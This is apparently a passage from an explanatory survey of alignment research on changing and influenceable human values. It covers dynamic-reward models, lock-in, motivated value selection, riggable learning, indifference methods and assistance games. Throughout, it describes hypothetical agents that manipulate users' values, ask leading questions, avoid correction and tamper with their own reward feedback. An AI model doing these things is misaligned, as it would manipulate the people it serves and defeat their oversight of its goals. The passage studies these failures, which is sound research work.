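One response is to make the AI indifferent to the update. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* describes an agent that receives new reward functions through an input terminal. A balancing term in its utility function makes it expect the same future utility whatever happens at the terminal. In the river example, the term would add 0.5 after the update to offset the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Apart from some degenerate cases, the agent then has no reason to hasten, delay or steer the update. But the term only covers changes made through the terminal.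 If the children might build the dam themselves, the AI would still gain by changing their minds.

The list of people needs updating too. Hibbard suggests that the people on it at each step decide by consensus who counts as human at the next step, so the list can come to include new kinds of beings. Under this rule, anyone the designers leave off the first list can join only if those already on it agree.

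### When the reward function can change

Hibbard adds updating to an agent that otherwise has a fixed goal. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) build changing values into the model from the start. They begin with a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, which has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition rule $\mathcal{T}$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. They add a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states, where each state $\theta$ includes anything in a person that affects how they judge what happens, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions.

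The result is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process,

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The AI's action can change both the world and the person. Each $\theta$, which is the evaluator $j$ in the notation used so far, has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same person can assign different rewards to the same event at different times.

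A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it has the highest expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. If one policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ the person could reach, the AI can follow it and nobody has to decide whose values count. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous.

The main example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state.

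| Who scores the step | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best for both Bobs. Natural Bob would never want to see such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the other Bob would always want to see it, even if he stopped being one.

Suppose the AI scores each step by Bob's values at that step, and he starts in his natural state. If it leaves him alone for $H$ steps, the total is $10H$. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, the first step costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so the total is

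$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200.$$

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and showing him conspiracy theories scores 0. Over three steps, showing him the theories scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and the advantage grows from there. So the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever its horizon is longer than two steps.

A defender of this rule might say that natural Bob's −100 is not negative enough. If he dreads decades as a conspiracy theorist, his score for the first step should reflect all of them. Over a hundred steps, he would have to score that first step below −8,900 to protect himself. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score from 100 a step to 1,000. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, and point out that the two Bobs could keep responding to each other with more extreme scores for ever.

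The pattern extends beyond Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and a change that the AI cannot undo. If the person's long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it by any margin, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person. Making the change loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain from the higher average keeps growing. If the change loses 30 units of reward and brings an extra 0.1 per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 300 steps.

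Making the AI short-sighted does not solve the problem. In another example, clickbait gives readers a little more satisfaction now but leaves them disillusioned with everything the system recommends. An AI that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait because it ignores the later disillusionment, which an AI that plans further ahead can take into account. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

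### Lock-in

If the AI scores every step by Bob's initial values, it leaves him alone when it meets him in his natural state, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist when it meets him as one. If he somehow recovered, he would no longer want the material, but the AI would show it to him anyway and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that measures the values of a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then encourages those ways of thinking, even if he would have come to question them later.

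An AI can also lock in people's values by keeping them away from experiences that might change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping someone play *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. The player initially cares only about delivering finished plates. In their model, doing something makes the player enjoy it more, so putting a single onion in a pot would leave them caring equally about onions and plates. A robot that evaluates outcomes by the player's initial values therefore blocks the player from ever using an onion, even though using one would have improved the game score.

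Hibbard's remedy is to measure people's values again from time to time. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because once the AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say at each new measurement that he wants to stay one.

Even continuous updating may slow people down. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models people whose personal AI assistants keep learning their values. A user's values $V$, the assistant's picture of them $M$, and the values $E$ that best suit current conditions are all points in a space. At each step, $V$ moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards $E$, because the user learns from experience, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $M$, because the assistant influences the user. Meanwhile $M$ moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $V$. If $E$ drifts at a steady speed $v$, the user ends up trailing behind it by

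$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\, v.$$

With the model's default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$, $v = 0.002$), the user trails by 0.08. Without the assistant's influence, the distance would be 0.04, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it would be 0.24. The assistant's picture of the user is always slightly out of date, so its influence pulls the user towards where they used to be. If the assistant learns faster, with $\lambda$ rising to 1 while $\alpha$ stays at 0.1, the distance falls to 0.044.

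Users may not notice the problem, because the gap between them and the assistant is $v/\lambda$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. At the default settings the gap is 0.02, however far behind both have fallen. The model assumes that people rely on an assistant as long as its picture of them is close, so they keep using it. In a simulation with a sudden large change in conditions, users with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly, while those with $\alpha = 0.5$ remained badly adapted and still used their assistants heavily.

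These results come from equations, and nobody has measured $\alpha$ in real users. The model also counts closeness to $E$ as success. If conditions came to reward cruelty, an assistant that slowed people's adaptation might do some good. But the model does show that an AI can hold people to their old values without trying to, even when its picture of them is almost up to date.

### The reluctant poet

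A fixed evaluator can also push people away from the values it uses. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

If the AI scores outcomes by Derek's initial values, its best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. By then he would score every further step at −10, but the AI doesn't count those scores. He comes to hate poetry as a side effect of the life he initially wanted, not because the AI aims for it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the AI would make the same decision however miserable the later Derek was.

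An AI that scored each step by Derek's values at the time would leave him alone. So the rule that ruined Bob protects Derek, and the rule that protected Bob in his natural state ruins Derek. (At least, Carroll and colleagues count pushing Derek into poetry as a mistake. They invite readers to disagree with such judgements, and someone who admires people that suffer for their art might do so here.)

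### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could maximise when people's values change. For each objective, the table lists what the AI would have to compute and the main failure they find.

| Objective | Whose values score each step | What the AI must compute | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | How each action changes the person's later values | It often rewards influence, as with Bob |
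| Final reward | The person's at the end | The values the person will end up with | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even at a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | One reading of the person's values | Lock-in, possible influence away from the initial values, and later misery without limit |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the AI | How the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that development, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
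| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the AI may not alter how those values develop | The same development, and whether a policy would disturb it | It is often so cautious that the AI does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The immediate result of each action | It still favours clickbait, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those that someone has picked out as correct | The verdict of that standpoint, which the person may never occupy | Someone has to choose the standpoint, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
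| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | Whether each of them prefers a policy to inaction | Often only inaction passes |

The last objective, their own proposal, combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing, judged by every reachable set of values. Among these policies, the AI picks one that can't be made better by one set of values without becoming worse by another. This protects both Bob and Derek, because each man has a possible self who would rather the AI did nothing.

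The river example shows how serious this drawback can be. The villagers could come to like a dirty river only if the AI can drug them. If it can, the hypothetical villagers who like the dirty river count as reachable. They would score doing nothing at 0.99 and cleaning the river at 0.2, so they veto the clean-up and the AI must leave the river dirty. If the AI had no drug, they would not be reachable and it could start cleaning. The more an AI can change people, the more possible people can object to its actions.

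Inaction is also hard to define. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Every option has some influence when a system has to show people something. And once AI has affected a whole society's schools, work and entertainment, it is very hard to say what people would have valued without it.

The difficulty is choosing the objective, not expressing it mathematically. Carroll and colleagues show that once someone has chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward function by including the whole history in the state.

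### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise between a person's different selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises the view he defends in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019): when people's values change over time, a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves should guide their choices. For an AI, one could write this as

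$$U(w) = \beta_{\text{past}} V(w, j_{\text{past}}) + \beta_{\text{now}} V(w, j_0) + \beta_{\text{future}} V(w, j(w)),$$

with weights that add up to 1. If all the weight goes to the present self, this is the fixed evaluator. If it all goes to the future self, it is the moving one.

Giving some weight to people's past values helps when their preferences have adapted to bad conditions. The villagers who had grown used to the pollution scored a dirty river at 0.75 and a clean-up at 0.7. Suppose that before the tannery came, they would have scored a dirty river at 0.2 and a clean-up at 0.7. If the AI gives their past selves more than about 9 per cent of the weight, and their present selves the rest, it cleans the river. But weighting the past may also give weight to prejudices that people were right to abandon.

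The weights matter a great deal, and the natural choice of counting every year of adult life equally works badly. Take a villager of thirty who became an adult at eighteen and will live to eighty. She has twelve adult years behind her and fifty ahead. If the AI drugs her, her past selves score the result at 0.1 and her future selves at 0.99, so the average is

$$\frac{12 \times 0.1 + 50 \times 0.99}{62} = 0.82.$$

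Cleaning the river would score 0.8, while the drug would average only 0.67 for a villager of forty. So the AI would drug the young but not their elders. Parfit's example of the addict raises a similar problem for theories that add up desires, since future selves can outweigh the present one simply because there are more of them.

An AI applying the proposal would have to reconstruct values that people no longer hold, predict the values they would hold under each plan, and put them all on a common scale. It would also need the weights, which it could not get from any amount of data about the villagers.

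### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy, or leave her alone. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the AI to nudge her, even at times when she is tired and won't welcome it.

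Many people will think that the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But no formula that uses only the states, actions, rewards and transitions can recommend both, because these are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves something out, but they doubt that anyone can put everything that matters into the numbers. They also mention the case for leaving Diana alone, which is that she may have good reason not to want the AI to bother her.

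The difference seems to be how the AI brings about the change. Nora Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite on this point, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. People's values can change, so an AI needs some way to separate changes it should respect from those it should prevent or ignore. An AI that treated every change as damage would obstruct learning and growing up, but it would have permission to manipulate people if it treated every change as progress.

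How a person was influenced is a better guide than the result. One can ask whether the person understood what was happening, whether they could have refused, and whether the influence gave them reasons or bypassed their judgement. Helping the villager with her fear of water, at her request, passes all three tests, while secretly drugging the mayor passes none. Most influence lies in between. Diana can refuse the nudge, but a trainer that has learned exactly when she is least likely to refuse partly bypasses her judgement.

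An AI that used such tests would have to model how a person's values change as well as what the person wants before and after. If two people came to hold the same values, one by reading about pollution and the other through flattery, the AI would have to treat the new values as authoritative only for the person who had read about pollution.

### Real change and noise

People sometimes change what they say without changing their values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how steady people's moral judgements are over periods of up to two weeks. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

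Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 patient pairs each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the features in a different order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks. The results cover the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

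On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair between about 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They did so least when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and more often when the features were more evenly divided. Participants who took longer to answer also tended to change their answers more often.

This much instability could reflect real changes of mind or noise, and a simple count doesn't distinguish them. Suppose two participants each see the same pair of patients ten times, twice in each of five sessions. The first picks patient A eight times and patient B twice, at random. The second picks A throughout the first four sessions and B throughout the last. Both are 80 per cent consistent. An AI should go by the majority of the first participant's answers, but the second may have come to a new view, in which case the AI should perhaps follow the latest answers.

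Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models' predictions matched, which suggests that the differences were not only random error. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. The researchers think that an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. But they conclude that people's choices alone reveal little about how or why they changed. For example, a participant who comes to use fewer features may have worked out what matters most, or may only have become bored.

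Instability also made people harder to predict. For participants who were unstable on both measures, models trained on their answers had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher than for those who were stable on both, and the errors grew over time. The study has limits as a guide to lasting change, since two weeks is short and the patients were imaginary. Its participants were also people willing to come back at least twice. But if people's answers vary this much when no AI is trying to influence them, an AI can't take every new answer as a new value. (What an AI should do about mistakes in reading values that haven't changed is a separate question.)

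### Limits on how an AI may change people

Since some influence is unavoidable, *Constructive Alignment* proposes to limit it. An AI would try to improve people's lives, as best it can estimate, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints. The first three concern people's preferences, which the proposal divides into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.

- Inner coherence limits how far the AI may set these layers against each other, for example by getting someone to work such long hours for their family that they never see them. The AI must estimate what each layer would have the person do and measure the disagreement.
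- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied people may be when they look back on what happened. The AI must predict how they will judge it at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far people's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline policy. The AI must predict their development under both policies and measure the distance.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences do not grow. The AI must know what people believe and how well the evidence supports it.
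- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the AI to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. It must estimate its own uncertainty and how much control people will have over their future, including over their own beliefs and preferences.

Epistemic integrity distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, whereas a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana about anything. The proposal can make this distinction because it represents beliefs separately from preferences, which adds information that the two identical examples left out. The distinction also requires someone to decide what counts as a factual error. *Constructive Alignment* advises caution where reliable evidence is limited.

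Reflective endorsement would protect Derek, who regrets becoming a poet. But it would not stop the river drug, because the altered villagers look back on the change with complete satisfaction. A thorough drug needn't cause conflict between their wants and their values or give them false beliefs. And an AI that is sure of its estimates has little need to keep their options open. Only bounded influence is left to rule out the drug.

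The proposal defines the distance at time $t$ as

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's policy, $\pi_0$ is the baseline and $d$ is some measure of distance. The AI must keep $\Delta_t$ below a maximum at every step, and keep the sum of all the $\Delta_t$ within a total budget.

A strict enough budget would stop the drug, but the formula compares average preferences, so the AI could still push people in opposite directions at random. Suppose a villager's love of the river would otherwise have been 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that moves it to 0.2 or 1.0 with equal probability leaves the average at 0.6, so the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by comparing all the ways preferences could develop and how probable each one is.

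A shift of 0.2 that lasts ten years uses 2.0 of the budget, while the same shift in the final year uses only 0.2, so the AI has the most freedom just before the period ends. The limit on each $\Delta_t$ restricts how far people may be from the baseline at any one time. Although it is meant to control how fast they change, the AI could move them the whole permitted distance in a single step.

Distance also doesn't show whether a change is good. Helping the villager who is afraid of water might move her as far from the baseline as a mild version of the drug would. *Constructive Alignment* leaves open the measure of distance, the size of the budget and the choice of baseline. It suggests that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education, and it accepts that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The villagers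 who grew used to the pollution are in a similar position. With no intervention as the baseline, an AI that took them to see a clean river would use up some of its budget if they came home wanting one.

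## What if the AI must learn values from people it can influence?

Reference times, weights and limits on influence all require the AI to be able to find out what people value. The fixed evaluator $j_0$ is a fact about people at a certain moment, and the AI has to infer it from what they say and do. Hibbard's agent used a record that was complete before the agent first acted. An AI that keeps learning as it works gets part of its evidence from people it has already dealt with, and it can affect what they tell it.

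### An answer as evidence and an answer as a goal

Suppose the villagers all want the same thing from their river, either swimming or boating. They decided before the AI arrived, but the AI doesn't know which they want and gives each a probability of 0.5. Swimming requires a difficult clean-up, and boating requires only a jetty.

| What the AI does | Score if the villagers want to swim | Score if they want to go boating |
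|---|---|---|
| Cleans the river | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Builds a jetty | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Before acting, the AI may ask one villager one question. If it asks plainly what she would most like to do on the river, she gives the true answer with probability 0.9. It could instead ask, "Wouldn't it be lovely to have boats here?" A villager who wants boats always says yes, and one who wants to swim says yes with probability 0.8.

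Consider an AI that takes the answer as its goal. If she says "boats", it will build the jetty and score 0.9. If she says "swimming", it will clean the river and score 0.6. The plain question makes the two answers equally likely, so it is worth 0.75. The leading question gets "boats" with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$, and is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.87.$$

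The AI asks the leading question.

Another AI takes the answer as evidence of what the villagers already wanted. It knows that most swimmers would also answer "boats" to the leading question, so hearing "boats" raises the probability that the villagers want boats from 0.5 to only $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. The jetty is then worth about 0.54.

| Question | Value to an AI whose goal is the answer | Value to an AI that treats the answer as evidence |
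|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Leading | 0.87 | 0.55 |

This AI asks the plain question. Its figures are also what the villagers can expect to get, judged by their own values. The two AIs would do the same thing after hearing the same answer to the same question, so they differ only in which question they choose to ask.

The first AI has a moving evaluator, because it scores outcomes by the values in the answer to its question, and its choice of question affects that answer. Its designers might well believe that they had given it a fixed evaluator, since it drugs no one and the villagers' values don't change.

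### Motivated value selection

An agent that learns its values must start with some, because otherwise it would have no reason to do anything. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies how these early values can lead an agent to manipulate what it learns next. Such an agent could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous words or pick its examples. For instance, many people would pull a lever to divert a train towards one person to save several others, but would not push someone in front of it, though the two cases are formally similar. An agent that had to generalise from a few simple cases could present whichever one got the response it wanted. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel it learns through and send itself the answers.

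Armstrong's main example is an agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to baking cakes being right and 0.5 to killing people being right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is right before it acts. If it asks, it will do whatever the programmer says. If it doesn't, it will cause three deaths, because it gives the two views equal weight and can cause more deaths than it can bake cakes.

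Suppose the agent scores everything by its present, undecided values. Each cake or death is then worth half a point. Asking leads to one cake or three deaths with equal probability, so it is worth

$$0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1) + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 3) = 1,$$

while not asking is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. The agent doesn't ask. This mistake is easy to make when trying to build a fixed evaluator. The designers want to hold people's values constant, but here they have held constant the AI's *estimate* of those values, which makes every correction look like a loss.

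If the agent instead scores each outcome by what it will have learned by then, asking is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, and it asks. But if it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, for a single cake, while not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent avoids the question because its values stay undecided until it hears the answer, even though it knows what the answer will be. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the programmer to confirm that the answer is "cake".

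People who reason well about facts can't do this. If they know that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that it rained, they should already believe that it rained. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. Let $C(u)$ mean that $u$ is the correct utility function. Then for every $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

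The agent may expect its beliefs to change, but they must not shift in either direction on average. The AI that treated the villager's answer as evidence obeys this rule. After the leading question, it has a 90% chance of assigning boats a probability of 0.56 and a 10% chance of assigning them 0. The average is 0.5, the probability it started with.

The rule is too weak. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three of one thing or one of the other, but won't learn which is which until just before it acts. If it never asks, it can expect a score of 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will say, "The right goal is the harder one", and it will make one of the harder thing and score 1. Cake and death are equally likely to be the harder one, so asking doesn't shift the expected probability that either is the right goal, yet the agent still avoids asking. Armstrong therefore requires the equation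 to hold given any fact $h$, including "cakes are the easy option". He doesn't know how to build such an agent in general, and he allows that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

The child whose career depends on which parent they ask is an example of a learner who can influence what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues vary this example to distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse.

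Let $h$ be the complete history of what an agent does and observes. A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that each reward function $R$ is the right one after that history. Let $\mu$ be the environment, which includes how each parent would answer if asked, and let $\xi$ be the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, so that

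$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The environment settles what the right reward function is, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays so at every later point in the history.

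If the child knows that the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, asking either parent reveals an answer that was already fixed, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. The process in the original example was riggable because the child knew that the parents would give different answers, and could therefore choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

Now suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Each career is then equally likely to be the right one whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still influence it. If the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking the right career and asking the father makes medicine the right career. No rule $\eta$ can give both results for the same environment.

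Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

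As a partial converse, any unriggable process leads to exactly the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of environments. That uninfluenceable process can involve strange goals. For the child with two independent parents, when both would say "banker", the reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. The child therefore acts as if it were learning a settled fact about a goal that nobody had in mind.

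An agent whose learning process is unriggable will never choose a policy that is certain to be worse than some other policy according to every candidate goal. Riggable learning can lead an agent to make such a choice, as when the child accepted a penalty to ask the mother and the river AI built its clinic.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The father stands nearby and the mother further away, and the researchers treat the mother's answer as correct. An ordinary learner gives each career half weight until it visits a parent, then adopts the goal that parent gives. A counterfactual learner adopts the goal the mother would give if asked.

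| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Score it gives itself | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then gets the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and gets the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

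In the first row, the ordinary learner walks to the mother even though it can already predict what she will say, because banking becomes its goal only when it hears her say it. Going straight for the money would be better whether its goal were to be a banker or a doctor, since it would save the walk. In the second row, the learner behaves like the agent that wouldn't ask about cake.

Everitt and colleagues call it feedback tampering when an agent influences the feedback that trains or updates its reward function. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to design its own update, which permanently sets its reward to the maximum. The results about agents that protect their own goals are of little help here, because the designers want this agent's goal to change, but only if the changes come from people.

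### Compensating the AI for whatever it learns

One remedy is to pay the AI so that it doesn't care what it learns. Suppose an agent now maximises $u$ and a signal will tell it to maximise $v$ instead. When the signal arrives, Armstrong sets its utility, apart from a constant carried over from earlier changes, to

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u).$$

The second term subtracts what the AI expects from its new goal. The third adds what it would have expected from the old goal if the signal had failed. The signal must have at least a tiny chance of failing for this last quantity to make sense. In the river example, an AI that currently aims at swimming expects 0.6. If the villager says "boats", it expects 0.9 from the jetty, loses 0.9, and gains 0.6. It ends up with 0.6 whatever she says, so it gains nothing by asking the leading question. The balancing term that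 made an AI neutral about the children's boating lake works the same way.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot with two jobs. It first works at the door of a concert hall, giving wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. Half of all guests are old enough, and judging by appearance is right two times in three. The robot loses a point each time it asks for identification. A human checks one guest in a hundred, corrects any mistake, and takes a point from the robot for it. The robot later works at the bar, where it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses one for each drink it serves to someone without.

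The robot can expect about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, because it can then sell everybody a drink. If a correction at the end of its shift on the door cancels whatever it stands to gain at the bar, the robot goes back to judging guests by how old they look.

The method doesn't require the designers to understand the reward functions involved, only to add and subtract their expected values. But it has several costs:

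- An indifferent AI doesn't want to learn. If asking the villager takes any effort, the river AI won't ask, and it has no reason to maintain the equipment that would carry her answer. Armstrong notes that designers could add a preference for learning, at the expense of the exact balance.
- It doesn't plan for its later goals. An AI that will be told tomorrow to provide boats would burn every boat in the village today if that made the water very slightly cleaner.
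- It has no reason to preserve the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could delete the correcting term without expecting to lose anything. They suggest letting it keep a tiny share of the new reward, to make the arrangement more stable. Armstrong also mentions the risk that such an agent would build other agents that lack the updating mechanism.

### Using what people would have said

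Another remedy is to have the AI learn from answers it had no chance to affect. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is. If someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write it itself. But if the goal is the reward that someone *would have written* in an hour's time had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again has no reason to write it itself, because doing so would not reveal what that person would have written.

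The designers choose a default policy, such as doing nothing, and the AI pursues whatever goal people would have given it if it had followed that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The river AI might pursue what the villagers would have told a visiting clerk who asked them plainly. It could still ask them leading questions, but it would use their replies only as evidence of what they would have told the clerk.

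With this remedy, people lose some of their actual control. The robot at the bar serves guests according to whether they *would* have a wristband if it had always checked their identification. It therefore goes by how old it thinks they are, and treats a real wristband only as evidence of their age. That is sensible at a bar, but the same approach is less attractive when people are ordering an AI to stop. Everitt and colleagues write that the agent may ignore an actual update if people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the villagers watch the jetty going up and realise that they have made a mistake. The AI ignores their objection because they would never have realised this if it had stayed switched off.

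The right answer also depends partly on the default policy. In the grid world, the researchers chose a default of walking to the mother, which made what she said correct. If the default had been walking to the father, what he said would have been correct, and the learner that obeyed him would have scored 5.2 instead of 2.45.

The AI must also be able to work out what would have happened. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if people respond to events in the same way in the actual world and the imagined one. This is plausible for a question that a clerk would have asked last week. It is much less so for a village that has lived with the AI for thirty years. (Some proposals imagine far more than a clerk's visit, such as long reflection in ideal conditions, and raise further problems.)

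Armstrong and O'Rourke also have a version that leaves people with some control. In it, the robot's reward at the bar depends only on the one guest in a hundred whom a human has checked. The robot can't affect who that will be and usually can't tell, so it does best by treating every guest as if they might be that guest. A village could do something similar by having independent interviewers question a few randomly chosen people. The AI's score would depend only on those interviews, which it must have no way to influence.

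### Values fixed before the AI acts

The AI that asked the plain question used a third remedy. It assumed that the villagers' goal was already settled and that its actions could not change that goal.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this assumption into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games. At the start, the game draws a world state and a value parameter $\theta$ from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both players act, and both receive the same reward,

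$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get that person coffee, and has no wish to drink any.

The robot can't gain by changing $\theta$, because $\theta$ never changes. It also has a reason to keep its evidence about $\theta$ clear, because knowing $\theta$ helps it serve the human better. Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams to show the same thing for a similar design called direct learning. Under conditions like those for an agent that foresees changes to its own settings, the agent's only possible reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended goal. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the ordinary learner tampered with its own settings, the direct-learning agent goes to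 the user as soon as it can.

The human has a reason to teach, too. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if the robot assumed she was working alone and had no idea of $\theta$ beforehand, it would then estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot concludes that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

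Seeking more information can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences. If the villagers would mind being questioned at night, the AI has to know that before it starts.

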